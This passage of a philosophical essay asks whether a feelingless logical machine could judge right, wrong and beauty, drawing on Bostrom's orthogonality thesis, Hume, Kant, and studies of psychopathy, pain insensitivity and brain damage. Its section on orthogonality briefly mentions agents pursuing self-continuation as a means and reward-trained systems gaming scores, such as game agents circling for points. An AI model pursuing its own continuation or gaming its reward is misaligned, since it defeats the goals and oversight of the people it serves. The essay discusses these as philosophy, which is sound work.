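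Pigliucci disagreed with both Dai and Yudkowsky. He thought Dai understood logic too narrowly, since it also includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning. He added that the fact that people reject each other's moral arguments proves little, since people also reject the evidence for evolution. He considered ethics closer to mathematics than to literary criticism. He argued against Yudkowsky that logic needs axioms, and that the assumption that conscious beings matter more than paperclips comes from neither logic nor physics. He thought it comes from biology, because human beings are social animals with certain needs.

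Pigliucci is right that the axioms have to come from somewhere. But biology can explain why people care about babies without showing that they ought to, and human nature also includes a good deal of cruelty, so someone has to choose which parts of it supply the axioms. One of Pigliucci's readers suggested that he and Yudkowsky disagreed less than Pigliucci thought, since Yudkowsky could accept that biology explains why people care about the function for what is right and not the one for paperclips. On that reading, a machine could compute what is right without feeling anything, once someone had given it the function.

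### The orthogonality thesis

If logic doesn't settle which of the two functions to prefer, greater intelligence may not settle it either. Bostrom's (2012) orthogonality thesis, presented in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. A brilliant agent and a dim one could both, in principle, want nearly anything. Bostrom's examples are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi and making as many paperclips as possible.

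By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows exceptions, since a very stupid system couldn't have very complicated goals, and an intelligent one that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible, and doesn't imply that engineers would find it easy to give a machine whichever goal they liked.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis fits well with Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, but Bostrom points out that it doesn't depend on that view. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a strong enough standing desire for paperclips might override them. Bostrom also doesn't need to decide whether Parfit's imagined man, who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays, is irrational. Even if he is, he could still be brilliant at planning for what he wants, such as scheduling all his operations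 for Tuesdays.

Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals would want some of the same things as means to those goals, such as staying in existence. This is much like Gewirth's third step. But Gewirth infers that the agent must claim a right to these things and grant others the same right, while Bostrom infers only that the agent will try to get them.

Many people believe that a superhuman reasoner would notice that paperclips are pointless and suffering is bad. Dung (2024) examines two arguments for this view in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* The first is that moral reasoning draws on the same abilities as other reasoning. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests, partly from evidence about psychopaths, that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out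 that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, though Dung mentions Werner Heisenberg as an exception.

Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, so a superintelligence might give perfect answers about what it ought to do and still not care. If it wants only paperclips, changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it has no motive to change. People do sometimes revise their deepest aims after thinking about them, but Dung answers that they don't revise basic drives such as the desire to breathe, and that machines may differ from people here anyway. The first answer is weak, since people have starved themselves for a cause.

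The second argument combines three claims: that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that whoever judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Together they seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act well. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the first claim, and 41 per cent towards internalism, the third. Dung notes, however, that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, who reject the third claim.

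In his view, internalism can't guarantee that a superintelligence would act morally, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a superintelligence said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would say that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but everyone would still be dead. His argument seems right, and it leaves open whether the machine could know the moral truth in some other sense.

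Dung also offers some evidence from machine learning. Engineers can train a system to do well by almost any measure of reward, including foolish ones, as in OpenAI's accident with the flipped sign. Programs that play video games have learned to go round in circles because this earned more points than finishing the game. Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce systems that can handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks. If only some rewards can produce such broad abilities, intelligence would limit which goals a system can have.

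Some moral realists argue that reason alone may be able to discover moral truths. A machine clever enough to outwit humanity would have to know calculus, and would know that no bachelor is married. No instrument detects these truths, yet reasoning can reach them, so perhaps it can also establish that suffering is bad. But a false belief about calculus eventually leads to a contradiction or a wrong prediction, such as that a bridge will hold, while a consistent preference for agony leads to neither, as the agent with reversed preferences showed. A realist therefore needs a test for moral truth beyond consistency and successful prediction.

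Hedonists think that anyone in pain can tell that it is bad. A machine that had never felt anything couldn't learn this in the same way. It might still take people's word for it, or try to give itself experiences to find out. If it succeeded, it would learn that suffering is bad by feeling it, so it would no longer be a purely logical machine.

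## Judgements of beauty and taste

Kant, the best-known rationalist, thought that reason alone could tell people their duties, but that they had to feel pleasure to judge something beautiful. Hume, the best-known opponent of rationalism, also thought that judging beauty required feeling. Because the two agree about beauty but not about morality, the case against a purely logical machine looks stronger for beauty than for right and wrong.

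Ordinary experience also supports this. Someone who hears exactly what the man did at the stove can condemn him without having been there, but can't tell whether a painting is beautiful from hearing that it is two metres wide and shows a pond at dusk, mostly in greens. Adding more measurements to the description wouldn't help much.

### Hume's true judges

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), argued that beauty isn't a quality of objects but belongs "entirely to the sentiment" of whoever contemplates them. Sceptics concluded that every such feeling is as good as any other, so that arguing about beauty is as pointless as arguing about whether something is really sweet or bitter. Hume replied that nobody believes this when the difference is large. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as mistaken as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife.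 (His other example, that John Bunyan is plainly inferior to Joseph Addison, has aged badly. Many critics would now reverse it.)

Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how one person's feeling can be better than another's. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume thought objects have qualities that naturally please or displease people, and that a person with delicate taste responds to even small amounts of them.

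A good critic needs this delicacy, good sense, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Hume held that the joint verdict of such critics is the standard of taste. This account would be circular if people identified good critics by whether they liked beautiful things. Hume answered that whether a critic has these qualities is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. He also relied on the test of time, noting that Homer, who had pleased Athens and Rome, still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later, after many changes of fashion.

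Even two good critics can differ without either being at fault. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thought it useless to ask which preference is right.

A chemical sensor could have detected the iron and the leather more reliably than the kinsmen did, but it would not have detected that the wine was good, because they judged that by enjoying it. A machine might still infer that the wine was good from the rules of taste, which Hume regarded as generalisations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages. So on his account a machine could learn the standard of taste as it could learn any other fact about a group of people, but it couldn't be one of the critics whose verdict sets that standard.

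### Kant on pleasure and proof

Kant's account of taste in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790) excludes the machine more firmly. He describes the pleasure we take in beauty as disinterested, meaning that it doesn't depend on wanting the thing to exist. In his example, a man asked whether a palace is beautiful might answer that he dislikes buildings made to be stared at, that the rich waste other people's labour on them, or that he would be content with a hut on a desert island. All of this may be true, but the question is whether merely contemplating the palace pleases him.

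Kant argued that if a person's pleasure in something doesn't depend on any private want, he will think that everyone else has the same grounds for it. Someone who says that wine from the Canaries is pleasant doesn't mind being corrected to "pleasant to me". But Kant thought it laughable to call a house or a poem "beautiful for me". When someone calls a thing beautiful, he demands that others agree, and thinks they lack taste if they don't.

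Someone who finds a thing beautiful can't prove to others that they should agree. Kant argued that no syllogism can establish that something is beautiful, because the person judging has to feel the pleasure for himself. He compared that person to a guest who hears that a dish contains only ingredients he likes but still has to taste it. Similarly, if a poem bores a listener, its author can cite every rule that famous critics have laid down, and the listener will sooner conclude that the rules are wrong than that he enjoyed the poem. Someone might also notice that he has liked every tulip he has seen and infer that all tulips are beautiful. Kant allowed this inference but called the result a logical judgement, not a judgement of taste.

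Kant traced the pleasure we take in beauty to two mental powers, imagination and understanding. Imagination puts together what the senses deliver, and understanding brings it under a concept, such as "tulip". When we perceive something beautiful, the two work in harmony and enliven each other, without any concept determining whether the thing is beautiful. He thought this pleasure was open to everyone because everyone needs the same two powers to know anything. This may explain how other people could share the pleasure, but it is less clear why they should feel it when looking at a tulip and not a cabbage.

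Kant wrote that animals without reason can find things pleasant, that the good concerns every rational being, and that beauty concerns only beings that are both rational and animal. A pure spirit therefore could not judge anything beautiful. Neither could a purely logical machine, though it could judge that something was good if it counted as rational in Kant's sense.

The machine would have a better chance of judging beauty if beauty followed a formula. Francis Hutcheson proposed that beautiful objects combine uniformity and variety in the right proportion. But wallpaper also combines the two, so using the formula means recognising the right kind of combination, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) doubts that someone with no taste could do that. If applying the formula requires taste, it would not help the machine.

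### Borrowing a critic's verdict

In 1980 the philosopher Richard Wollheim stated what philosophers now call the acquaintance principle. He wrote that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects", and that people can pass them on to one another only within very narrow limits. This would mean that a machine that knows about beauty only from what people have written could not make such judgements.

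Suppose a woman has trusted a critic for years, and he writes that a new film is beautiful. May she call it beautiful before seeing it? In *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, Nanay asks why anyone should read film critics if nothing they write can justify the reader's own judgement. One answer is that critics tell her which films to see and what to look for. But if she buys a ticket because the critic called the film beautiful, she seems to have believed him.

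Philosophers who think that people shouldn't take a critic's word about beauty are known as pessimists, and their opponents as optimists. Some pessimists think that a critic's word can't give someone knowledge. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accept that it can but think that people still shouldn't form beliefs in this way. C. Thi Nguyen, for example, argues that the point of engaging with art is more to work out a judgement than to end up with a correct one, so relying on a critic is like taking a taxi to the finish of a marathon. This explains what someone who relies on a critic misses, but that person can still end up with a correct judgement. Aaron Meskin urges caution because people who praise works of art are often snobbish or ill-informed, though this is no objection to believing a critic who is neither.

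The acquaintance principle is too demanding if read strictly, since a good photograph of a painting can be enough to judge some of its qualities. Conceptual art is another problem for the principle, because the idea may matter more than the object. *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (Sauchelli, 2023) argues that a qualified version survives such counterexamples, but philosophers still disagree about how to interpret the principle (Tooming, 2026).

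Malcolm Budd replies on the optimists' behalf that to understand the claim that the film is beautiful, the woman needs only a general grasp of beauty, not an experience of this film's particular beauty. In the same way, she can understand that a scarf is green without having seen its exact shade. But her position differs from a machine's because she has seen other green things and enjoyed other films. A machine that has never enjoyed anything may lack even a general grasp of beauty.

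Philosophers disagree about whether someone can learn from a critic that a film is beautiful, but both sides agree that she can appreciate it only by watching it. A machine without feelings can't make aesthetic judgements if they are states of appreciation, but if they are beliefs, it might form them by relying on people who do appreciate things. English speakers often distinguish relying on others from appreciating a film themselves by saying that a film they haven't seen is "supposed to be" beautiful.

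### People who don't enjoy music

Some healthy people perceive music normally but get little or no pleasure from it. Mas-Herrero, Zatorre and colleagues (2014) identified a group of them in *Dissociation between musical and monetary reward responses in specific musical anhedonia*. These people weren't depressed, but they gave low pleasure ratings to music that other people enjoy, and their bodies showed none of the usual involuntary responses to it. They responded normally to winning money, so the researchers concluded that the group's capacity for pleasure was not weak in general.

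Martínez-Molina, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2016), in *Neural correlates of specific musical anhedonia*, scanned the brains of 45 people, divided into three groups of 15 by how much they enjoyed music. In the group that didn't enjoy it, music produced less activity than usual in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, but a gambling task produced a normal amount. Josep Marco-Pallarés, one of the researchers, says in Neuroscience News that the areas for hearing and for reward both work but are poorly connected. *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* reports unusual connections between such areas in one severe case.

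Musical anhedonia, a lack of pleasure in music, seems to be a narrow condition. An encyclopedia article, *Musical anhedonia*, reports that people who have it enjoy paintings as much as others do, look at them for as long, and show similar changes in skin conductance, a measure of arousal. In *Musical anhedonia, timbre, and the rewards of music listening*, people with the condition found unpleasant synthesized sounds as unpleasant as other listeners did.

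Musical anhedonia may not even reduce pleasure in every aspect of music. Romkey, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged in people with musical anhedonia*, played ten-second piano patterns to 17 people with the condition and 17 others of similar age, sex and musical training. After each pattern, the listeners rated from one to five how much pleasure they felt and how much they wanted to move. The researchers expected the people with musical anhedonia to report less pleasure, but found no significant difference between the groups in either rating. Their analysis suggested that rhythm and harmony affected pleasure in people with the condition through the urge to move. With 17 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and short computer-made patterns are very different from a symphony.

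People with musical anhedonia can follow a beat and notice differences in pitch, so they can presumably tell a polished performance from one full of wrong notes. It is less clear whether they can judge that a piece is beautiful, because Romkey and colleagues asked about pleasure and wanting to move, not about beauty, and the earlier experiments also measured enjoyment. A better test would use unfamiliar music, because anyone can repeat the common opinion that Bach is beautiful. Researchers could play two musical settings of the same text, ask which is more beautiful and why, and compare the answers with those of people who enjoy music.

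If people with musical anhedonia gave the same answers as other people, Kant could say that they had only predicted what others would enjoy, and an optimist could say that they had true beliefs about beauty. Either way, the result would be only weak evidence about machines, because these people enjoy paintings and so know from experience what it is like to find something beautiful.

### Predicting a rating and finding something beautiful

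Engineers can train a program to predict people's judgements of taste. They give it thousands of photographs that people have scored, and adjust it until its scores come close to the human ones. OpenAI's reward model learned from labelers' choices in much the same way.

A program that predicts the scores well must be responding to features that correlate with what people like, but that doesn't mean the program likes anything. A concert promoter who dislikes opera may still know which soprano will sell out the hall.

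Engineers often compare the program's scores with people's average score, which isn't Hume's standard. The average gives someone rushing through photographs as much weight as a practised critic. It can also hide disagreement, since a photograph that half the raters love and half hate may get the same average as one that bores them all. Engineers could deal with both problems by using only good critics and predicting each critic's scores separately. The program would then be better at finding out what meets Hume's standard, but it still wouldn't be one of the judges.

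Kant would have put even a perfect prediction in the same class as the judgement that all tulips are beautiful, because the program infers a photograph's score from how people responded to similar photographs. He also thought that anyone who calls a thing beautiful demands agreement rather than predicting it, so his young poet can go on thinking his poem beautiful when the public and all his friends dislike it. The poet may be wrong, and Kant expected him to change his mind as his judgement improved, but he is disagreeing with them. When the program's score differs from the raters', its engineers count the difference as an error. A language model can write a review that dissents from the majority, but it learned to write reviews from human critics, so it may only be predicting what a dissenting critic would say.

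### Where moral judgement resembles taste

Moral judgements, like judgements of beauty, claim everyone's agreement. A man who said that burning children was "wrong for me" would sound at least as odd as one who called his coat "beautiful for me". Prejudice spoils both kinds of judgement. Hume wanted a critic to forget his friendships and grudges and consider himself "as a man in general", and he asked for something close to this from people judging someone's character.

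In *The Morality Machine*, Badger compares moral judgement with judgements about liquorice and films. Two friends who disagree about liquorice have little to discuss. If they disagree about a film, they can talk about the acting and the direction, and one may persuade the other that it was really a satire. Badger thinks moral judgement is unlike both mathematics and disliking liquorice, and perhaps a little more objective than film criticism.

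He also describes a game in which his students ranked moral principles and then had to apply their ranking to hard cases. Most of the frustrated players wanted to change the ranking to suit how they felt about each case, which he didn't allow. The same rule would be strange for film-goers, who can love one slow film and hate another without having to give a principle that separates them. But people expect someone who condemns one act and excuses another to point to a relevant difference. Reasoning therefore has a larger role in moral judgement than in taste, though it doesn't supply the principles.

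Differences of taste can also be blameless in a way that many moral differences aren't. Readers can leave the choice between Ovid and Tacitus open, but someone has to decide whether to stop the man at the stove. Hume thought that a reader can easily go along with a poet's outdated opinions about the world, but not with a poet's approval of cruelty, which he considered a real flaw in the poem.

Hume's argument from motivation is less useful for beauty than for morals. If Kant is right that pleasure in beauty is disinterested, a person can find a palace beautiful without wanting to do anything about it. The reason to think that judgements of beauty require feeling is instead that they rest on the judge's own pleasure. Judging an act wrong doesn't so obviously rest on the judge's own displeasure, so a machine that couldn't find anything beautiful might still be able to judge acts wrong.

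Wollheim exempted moral judgements from the acquaintance principle. Some philosophers think that a person who condemns an act purely on a friend's word lacks an understanding of the reasons, but a description of the act can supply those. She doesn't need to have seen, for example, a child's hand on a hot stove. It is harder to say whether she would understand why the burn matters if she had never felt pain.

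## People who lack a sensation or an emotion

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare genetic condition, have never felt pain, and could leave a hand on a hot stove until they smelled it burning. If people have to know what a burn feels like to understand why burning a child is wrong, people with this condition should struggle to understand it. Other people feel pain but have unusually weak emotions, or can't tell which emotion they are having. If moral judgement needs emotion, their moral judgements should be abnormal. Researchers have studied people with all these conditions, but have asked moral questions almost only of those whose emotions are unusual.

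### Recognising a pain one has never had

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), by the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues, reports three tests of pain-insensitive patients. The patients rated how much situations described in words would hurt, looked at the faces of people in pain, and watched video clips of painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted. They rated the described situations much as other people did, and were about as ready to see pain in a face. But they rated the events in the clips as less painful than other people did, disagreed more among themselves, and found the clips less upsetting.

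A patient would therefore probably recognise the child's agony if she screamed, but might underestimate the burn if she made no sound. Patients who scored higher on emotional empathy were better at acknowledging other people's pain. Among people who feel pain, ratings of others' pain were not related to empathy, perhaps because they could draw on memories of their own burns and cuts.

In 2009 Danziger's team scanned the brains of 13 patients who can't feel pain and 13 other people while they watched body parts being injured and faces in pain. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that researchers had associated with feeling pain, responded in both groups. Danziger told Science News that he had expected a huge difference (*I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*). He thought the patients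 might be relating the injuries to emotional pain they had felt. In support of this, the more empathic patients had more activity in midline brain regions that help people take another's perspective. The scanner couldn't get a reading from the amygdala, a region important for emotion, so the groups may have differed there.

Both studies measured the recognition of pain, not moral judgement. Someone can see exactly how much a burn hurts and not care, or underestimate it and still condemn the person who caused it. The patients have also known other kinds of suffering, such as grief and rejection, and may be able to form an idea of physical pain from these, as with Hume's missing shade of blue. We therefore can't infer from their success how well a mind that had never suffered at all would do.

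### Psychopaths and the moral/conventional test

Psychopaths are the people most often proposed as real-life amoralists. Clinicians identify them with the Psychopathy Checklist, which uses interviews and official records to score people on traits such as callousness, shallow emotion, lack of guilt and impulsiveness. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, so the cut-off between psychopaths and others is partly a convention.

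The claim that psychopaths don't understand morality rests largely on one test. Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that people taking it judge whether a wrong act would become acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class, which breaks a convention, would be fine if the teacher permitted it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong.

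In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave this test to ten psychopathic offenders and ten others. The psychopaths drew the distinction poorly. Surprisingly, they tended to say that no transgression would be acceptable, whoever permitted it, so they treated wearing pyjamas to a restaurant much like hitting someone. Blair thought that they lacked empathy and so didn't see what was special about acts with victims. He suggested that they were so strict because they wanted to seem reformed. This is plausible, but if so, their answers are poor evidence of what they understood.

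Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove this incentive. They asked 109 prisoners, who varied in psychopathy, to choose whether each act was a moral or a conventional wrong, so that nobody could do well by condemning everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he sorted the acts, although his IQ and certain psychopathic traits did. But a prisoner could pass this version by knowing how other people sort the acts, without sharing their view.

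Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) combined 23 sets of results from 4,376 people on several kinds of moral task in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* They found that psychopathy was only weakly associated with abnormal moral judgement. This rules out the popular picture of psychopaths as people who can't tell right from wrong, at least as far as their verdicts go. The combined results can't show how they reach those verdicts, and are affected by the faults of the original tasks.

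### What psychopaths would do and what they call acceptable

Many of those tasks are dilemmas in which one person's death would save several others. Psychologists call them "personal" if the killing is direct, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, and "impersonal" if it is more remote, such as diverting the trolley with a switch. They call accepting the sacrifice "utilitarian". If most of us refuse to push because harming people horrifies us, psychopaths should be more willing to push.

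In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. All three groups accepted impersonal killing more often than personal killing, and the groups didn't differ significantly on either. In a separate stress test, the psychopaths' levels of the hormone cortisol had hardly risen, which suggests that their emotions were blunted. The researchers concluded that ordinary social emotions aren't necessary for judging such cases, though they may be necessary for caring about the judgement.

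With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In eight of the eleven personal dilemmas in which the killing would benefit other people, the psychopaths were on average more willing to accept it than the men without convictions. In four, their acceptance rate was 20 to 40 percentage points higher than the other groups'. The cut-off score for psychopathy was 26, lower than the 30 usual in North America, so some of these men would not have counted as psychopaths there.

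The wording of the question may matter as well. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave ten dilemmas to 102 French students. In one, deadly fumes are drifting towards 53 hospital patients, and the student can divert the fumes into a room where one patient is asleep. Each student answered whether doing this was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would. Those who scored ten points higher on the part of the psychopathy questionnaire about callousness and manipulation had about 50% higher odds of saying so. The same traits didn't significantly predict what students called acceptable.

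This looks like a mild version of the amoralist, with judgement intact and only choice affected. But the students were healthy, 91 of them were women, and they rated their own psychopathic traits, so the sample may not have included any psychopaths. Also, a significant result for one question and a non-significant result for the other doesn't establish that the two differ.

Tassy and colleagues hoped that the distinction would explain why earlier studies disagreed. They thought psychopaths had given normal answers when researchers asked what was moral, and cited Cima and colleagues as an example. But Cima and colleagues report asking "Would you X?", so the explanation doesn't fit their study. Their main evidence that psychopaths know right from wrong therefore consists of answers about what psychopaths would do. They also gave a questionnaire about matters such as the importance of keeping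 promises and not stealing, and the groups didn't differ significantly on that either.

Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out in *Beyond Trolleyology* that someone may push the man because he cares a lot about the five people on the track or because he cares little about the man. The second explanation seems more likely for psychopaths, but both produce the same answer. The utilitarian option in these dilemmas also usually requires acting, so a general readiness to act can be mistaken for a moral opinion. Varying the cases can separate these explanations. For instance, a man might already be falling in front of the trolley, so that saving the five means not grabbing his arm. Someone who simply prefers to do nothing would neither push the man in the original case nor catch the falling man.

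### Causing fear and causing injury

Psychopaths may have trouble with only some kinds of harm. They seem to find physical pain unpleasant, but they feel little fear and often fail to recognise it in other people. One sex offender told an interviewer that he didn't really understand his victims' fear, because he had been frightened himself "and it wasn't unpleasant".

Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, tested whether people with more psychopathic traits would be more lenient specifically about frightening others. In their first study, 40 people from around Georgetown University judged whether it was acceptable to make various remarks to somebody, such as "You better watch your back". Those with higher psychopathy scores found the frightening remarks more acceptable (a correlation of 0.35), but they viewed physical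 harm about the same as everyone else did. Statistically, their leniency seemed to depend partly on how they thought they themselves would feel because of the remarks.

To measure physical harm, that study used a questionnaire about abstract principles, and answering it isn't much like judging a threat. So the researchers wrote eight dilemmas, each in four versions, in which the victim was injured, frightened, both or neither. Across three studies, they found that psychopathic traits impaired judgements about causing fear but barely affected judgements about causing injury. The first two studies had small samples, drawn from the university and the surrounding community, not from prisons.

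This is some of the best evidence that a particular judgement depends on a particular feeling, because the defect in the judgement is about as narrow as the defect in the feeling. A rationalist could still say that the offender made a factual mistake. He thought fear wasn't unpleasant, so he didn't realise how badly he was treating his victims. On this view, people need feeling to learn what fear is like for someone else, but they might then work out without further feeling that causing fear is wrong. They might also believe others who tell them that fear is horrible.

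Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the prison study of the moral/conventional test, has since looked for deficits in psychopaths that their explicit answers don't reveal. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, he describes experiments that measured whether words such as "murder" automatically triggered a negative response in prisoners in under a second. They did in prisoners low in psychopathy, but the effect was much weaker or absent in those high in psychopathy, who still responded normally to unpleasant words unrelated to morality. People can't easily fake reactions this fast. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them, and that they use moral words only in inverted commas, to mean what other people call right or wrong.

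The experiments seem to show that the prisoners' verdicts lacked something that usually comes with a moral verdict. Whether the prisoners lacked moral judgement depends on whether a quick negative response is part of judging an act wrong or only a common effect of it. An externalist would say it is an effect, and that the psychopaths judged murder wrong without minding it.

### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

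A stroke or tumour can blunt a person's previously ordinary emotions by damaging the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low behind the forehead, near the middle of the brain. People with this damage usually keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules but lose much of their capacity for guilt, compassion and embarrassment. They also often make disastrous decisions about money and relationships.

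The neurologist Antonio Damasio explained these decisions with his somatic-marker hypothesis, which he set out in *Descartes' Error* (1994). When an action turns out badly, the brain associates it with the unpleasant bodily state that followed. When the person later considers something similar, the ventromedial cortex helps bring back part of that state, such as a tight stomach or sweating palms. This marks the option as bad before the person has reasoned through its consequences. Without such markers, patients can list the pros and cons of a plan and still choose badly.

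Damasio's group tested this with a card game in which some decks pay well at first but lose money in the long run. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before they reached for a bad deck, and learned to avoid it. Patients with ventromedial damage didn't sweat beforehand and kept choosing the bad decks. Critics later found that healthy players can often say which decks are bad by the time they start avoiding them, so knowledge may guide the choice and cause the sweat. Damasio also thought markers could work without the person noticing them. If so, a marker is a stored evaluation that steers choice and needn't be a feeling, so a consistent agent could have one too.

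Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave moral dilemmas to six of these patients. They compared them with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 with none. On 18 questions with no moral content the groups gave similar answers. The moral scenarios came out like this:

| Scenarios | Number | Example | The six patients |
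|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal harm | 11 | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | Answered like the others |
| Personal harm, easy | 8 | Abandoning your baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | Always refused, like nearly everyone else |
| Personal harm, hard | 13 | Smothering your baby to save a number of people | Agreed more often than either other group, in all 13 cases |

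In the hard cases, the odds that a patient would agree were about five times the odds for the other groups. Koenigs and colleagues suggested that the patients relied on the rules they still knew, such as not harming people and saving as many as possible. If a woman wants to abandon her baby for convenience, no rule supports her, so the patients say no. If smothering a baby would save a whole group, the rules conflict. Most people's horror at the act then helps them decide, but the patients feel little horror, so they are more inclined to favour saving the group.

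Other evidence fits this. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which healthy people whose skin responded more strongly to such dilemmas were less willing to endorse the harm. Patients with ventromedial damage endorsed it without the usual skin response beforehand. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region needed for memory. These patients were more emotionally aroused than healthy people and accepted fewer sacrifices.

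Koenigs and colleagues concluded that emotion is necessary for only some moral judgements. Even this may be too strong, because they too asked "Would you...?", so the patients may have differed in what they were willing to do rather than in what they thought right. Cima and colleagues also asked why a lack of guilt or embarrassment should change answers only to these dilemmas. They suggested that some other process might decide that smothering the baby is bad, while emotion, like a volume control, sets how bad it seems.

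The damage affects more than emotion. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, the patients pay too little attention to intentions and judge mainly by outcomes, so a failed poisoning may seem less bad to them than to other people. The review suggests that they have trouble thinking about anything beyond what is in front of them, including other people's plans and the future effects of their own actions. Researchers therefore can't easily tell whether these patients condemn the poisoner less because they feel less or because they don't properly consider what the poisoner meant to do.

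The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys parts of the front of the brain, raises the same difficulty. Loss of empathy is an early symptom. In *Primary empathy deficits in frontotemporal dementia*, Baez, Manes and colleagues (2014) tested 37 patients, four of whom couldn't do the main task, and 30 healthy people. The participants watched short animations of one person hurting another on purpose or by accident, for example by stepping on someone's toe, and rated how sorry they felt for the victim, how wrong the act was and how much punishment it deserved. The patients answered a questionnaire about social norms normally, but showed less concern for the victims and rated the acts abnormally.

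When the researchers then controlled for the patients' problems with planning, attention, reading emotions and understanding other minds, the loss of concern remained, but these other problems seemed to account for the unusual moral ratings. This counts against a simple sentimentalist view, on which patients would judge abnormally because they had stopped caring. It doesn't refute the view, because some of the abilities the researchers controlled for, such as recognising sadness in a voice or face, may themselves depend on feeling.

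### People who can't identify their feelings

People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying what they feel. They may notice that they are upset without knowing whether they are angry, sad or disgusted. The trait varies across the general population, and people who have more of it tend to show less concern for others.

Patil and Silani (2014), in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, surveyed 331 Italian speakers online, measuring their alexithymia and several kinds of empathy. Participants also rated, from one to seven, how morally appropriate the sacrifice was in two dilemmas, one about pushing a man off a footbridge and one about diverting poisonous fumes. Those higher in alexithymia found pushing the man more appropriate, which the researchers attributed to their weaker feelings of concern.

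Unlike most of the studies of psychopathy and brain damage, this survey asked about appropriateness, so it bears more directly on judgement. But a survey taken at one time can't establish that weaker concern caused the judgements. There was only one dilemma of each kind, and everyone saw the footbridge dilemma before the fumes dilemma. The survey also relied on people with poor insight into their feelings to report those feelings accurately.

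### Kennett on autism and duty

Jeanette Kennett's *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) argues that duty can motivate moral behaviour in place of empathy. People commonly describe both psychopaths and autistic people as lacking empathy, yet many autistic people are conscientious, care a great deal about fairness, and patiently reason out what other people need when they can't sense it. If Hume was right that moral concern grows out of sympathy, both groups should be indifferent to morality. Kennett concluded that what psychopaths lack is a concern to act on reasons, and that Kant gives a better account of this than Hume.

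Her critics replied that "empathy" covers two abilities: working out what other people think and feel, and caring about what they feel. Many autistic people find the first difficult, but many are distressed when they realise someone is suffering. Psychopaths are closer to the opposite, since a skilled manipulator has to know what his victims feel. In studies by Blair in the 1990s, autistic children distinguished moral rules from conventions and reacted physically to pictures of people in distress. On this account, autistic people have the part of empathy that sentimentalists think morality requires, so they aren't examples of people who act from duty without feeling.

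Victoria McGeer raised a different objection, that an autistic person's devotion to rules might come from a strong emotional need for order. The concern for duty would then itself be a feeling. A Kantian can accept some of this, because Kant thought that recognising one's duty produces a feeling of respect. The question is then whether the person values the rule because it makes the world orderly or because they see a reason for it, and their behaviour may be the same either way.

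Alexithymia complicates the argument, because it is common among autistic people but distinct from autism. In 2016, Patil, Silani and others gave personal dilemmas to autistic adults, who answered much as other people did, apparently because two influences cancelled out. Alexithymia was associated with accepting the sacrifice, through weaker concern for the victim, while autistic traits were associated with refusing it, through greater personal distress. People with unusual feelings can therefore reach normal verdicts, and a normal verdict doesn't prove that the person judged without feeling.

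### Learning morality and using it

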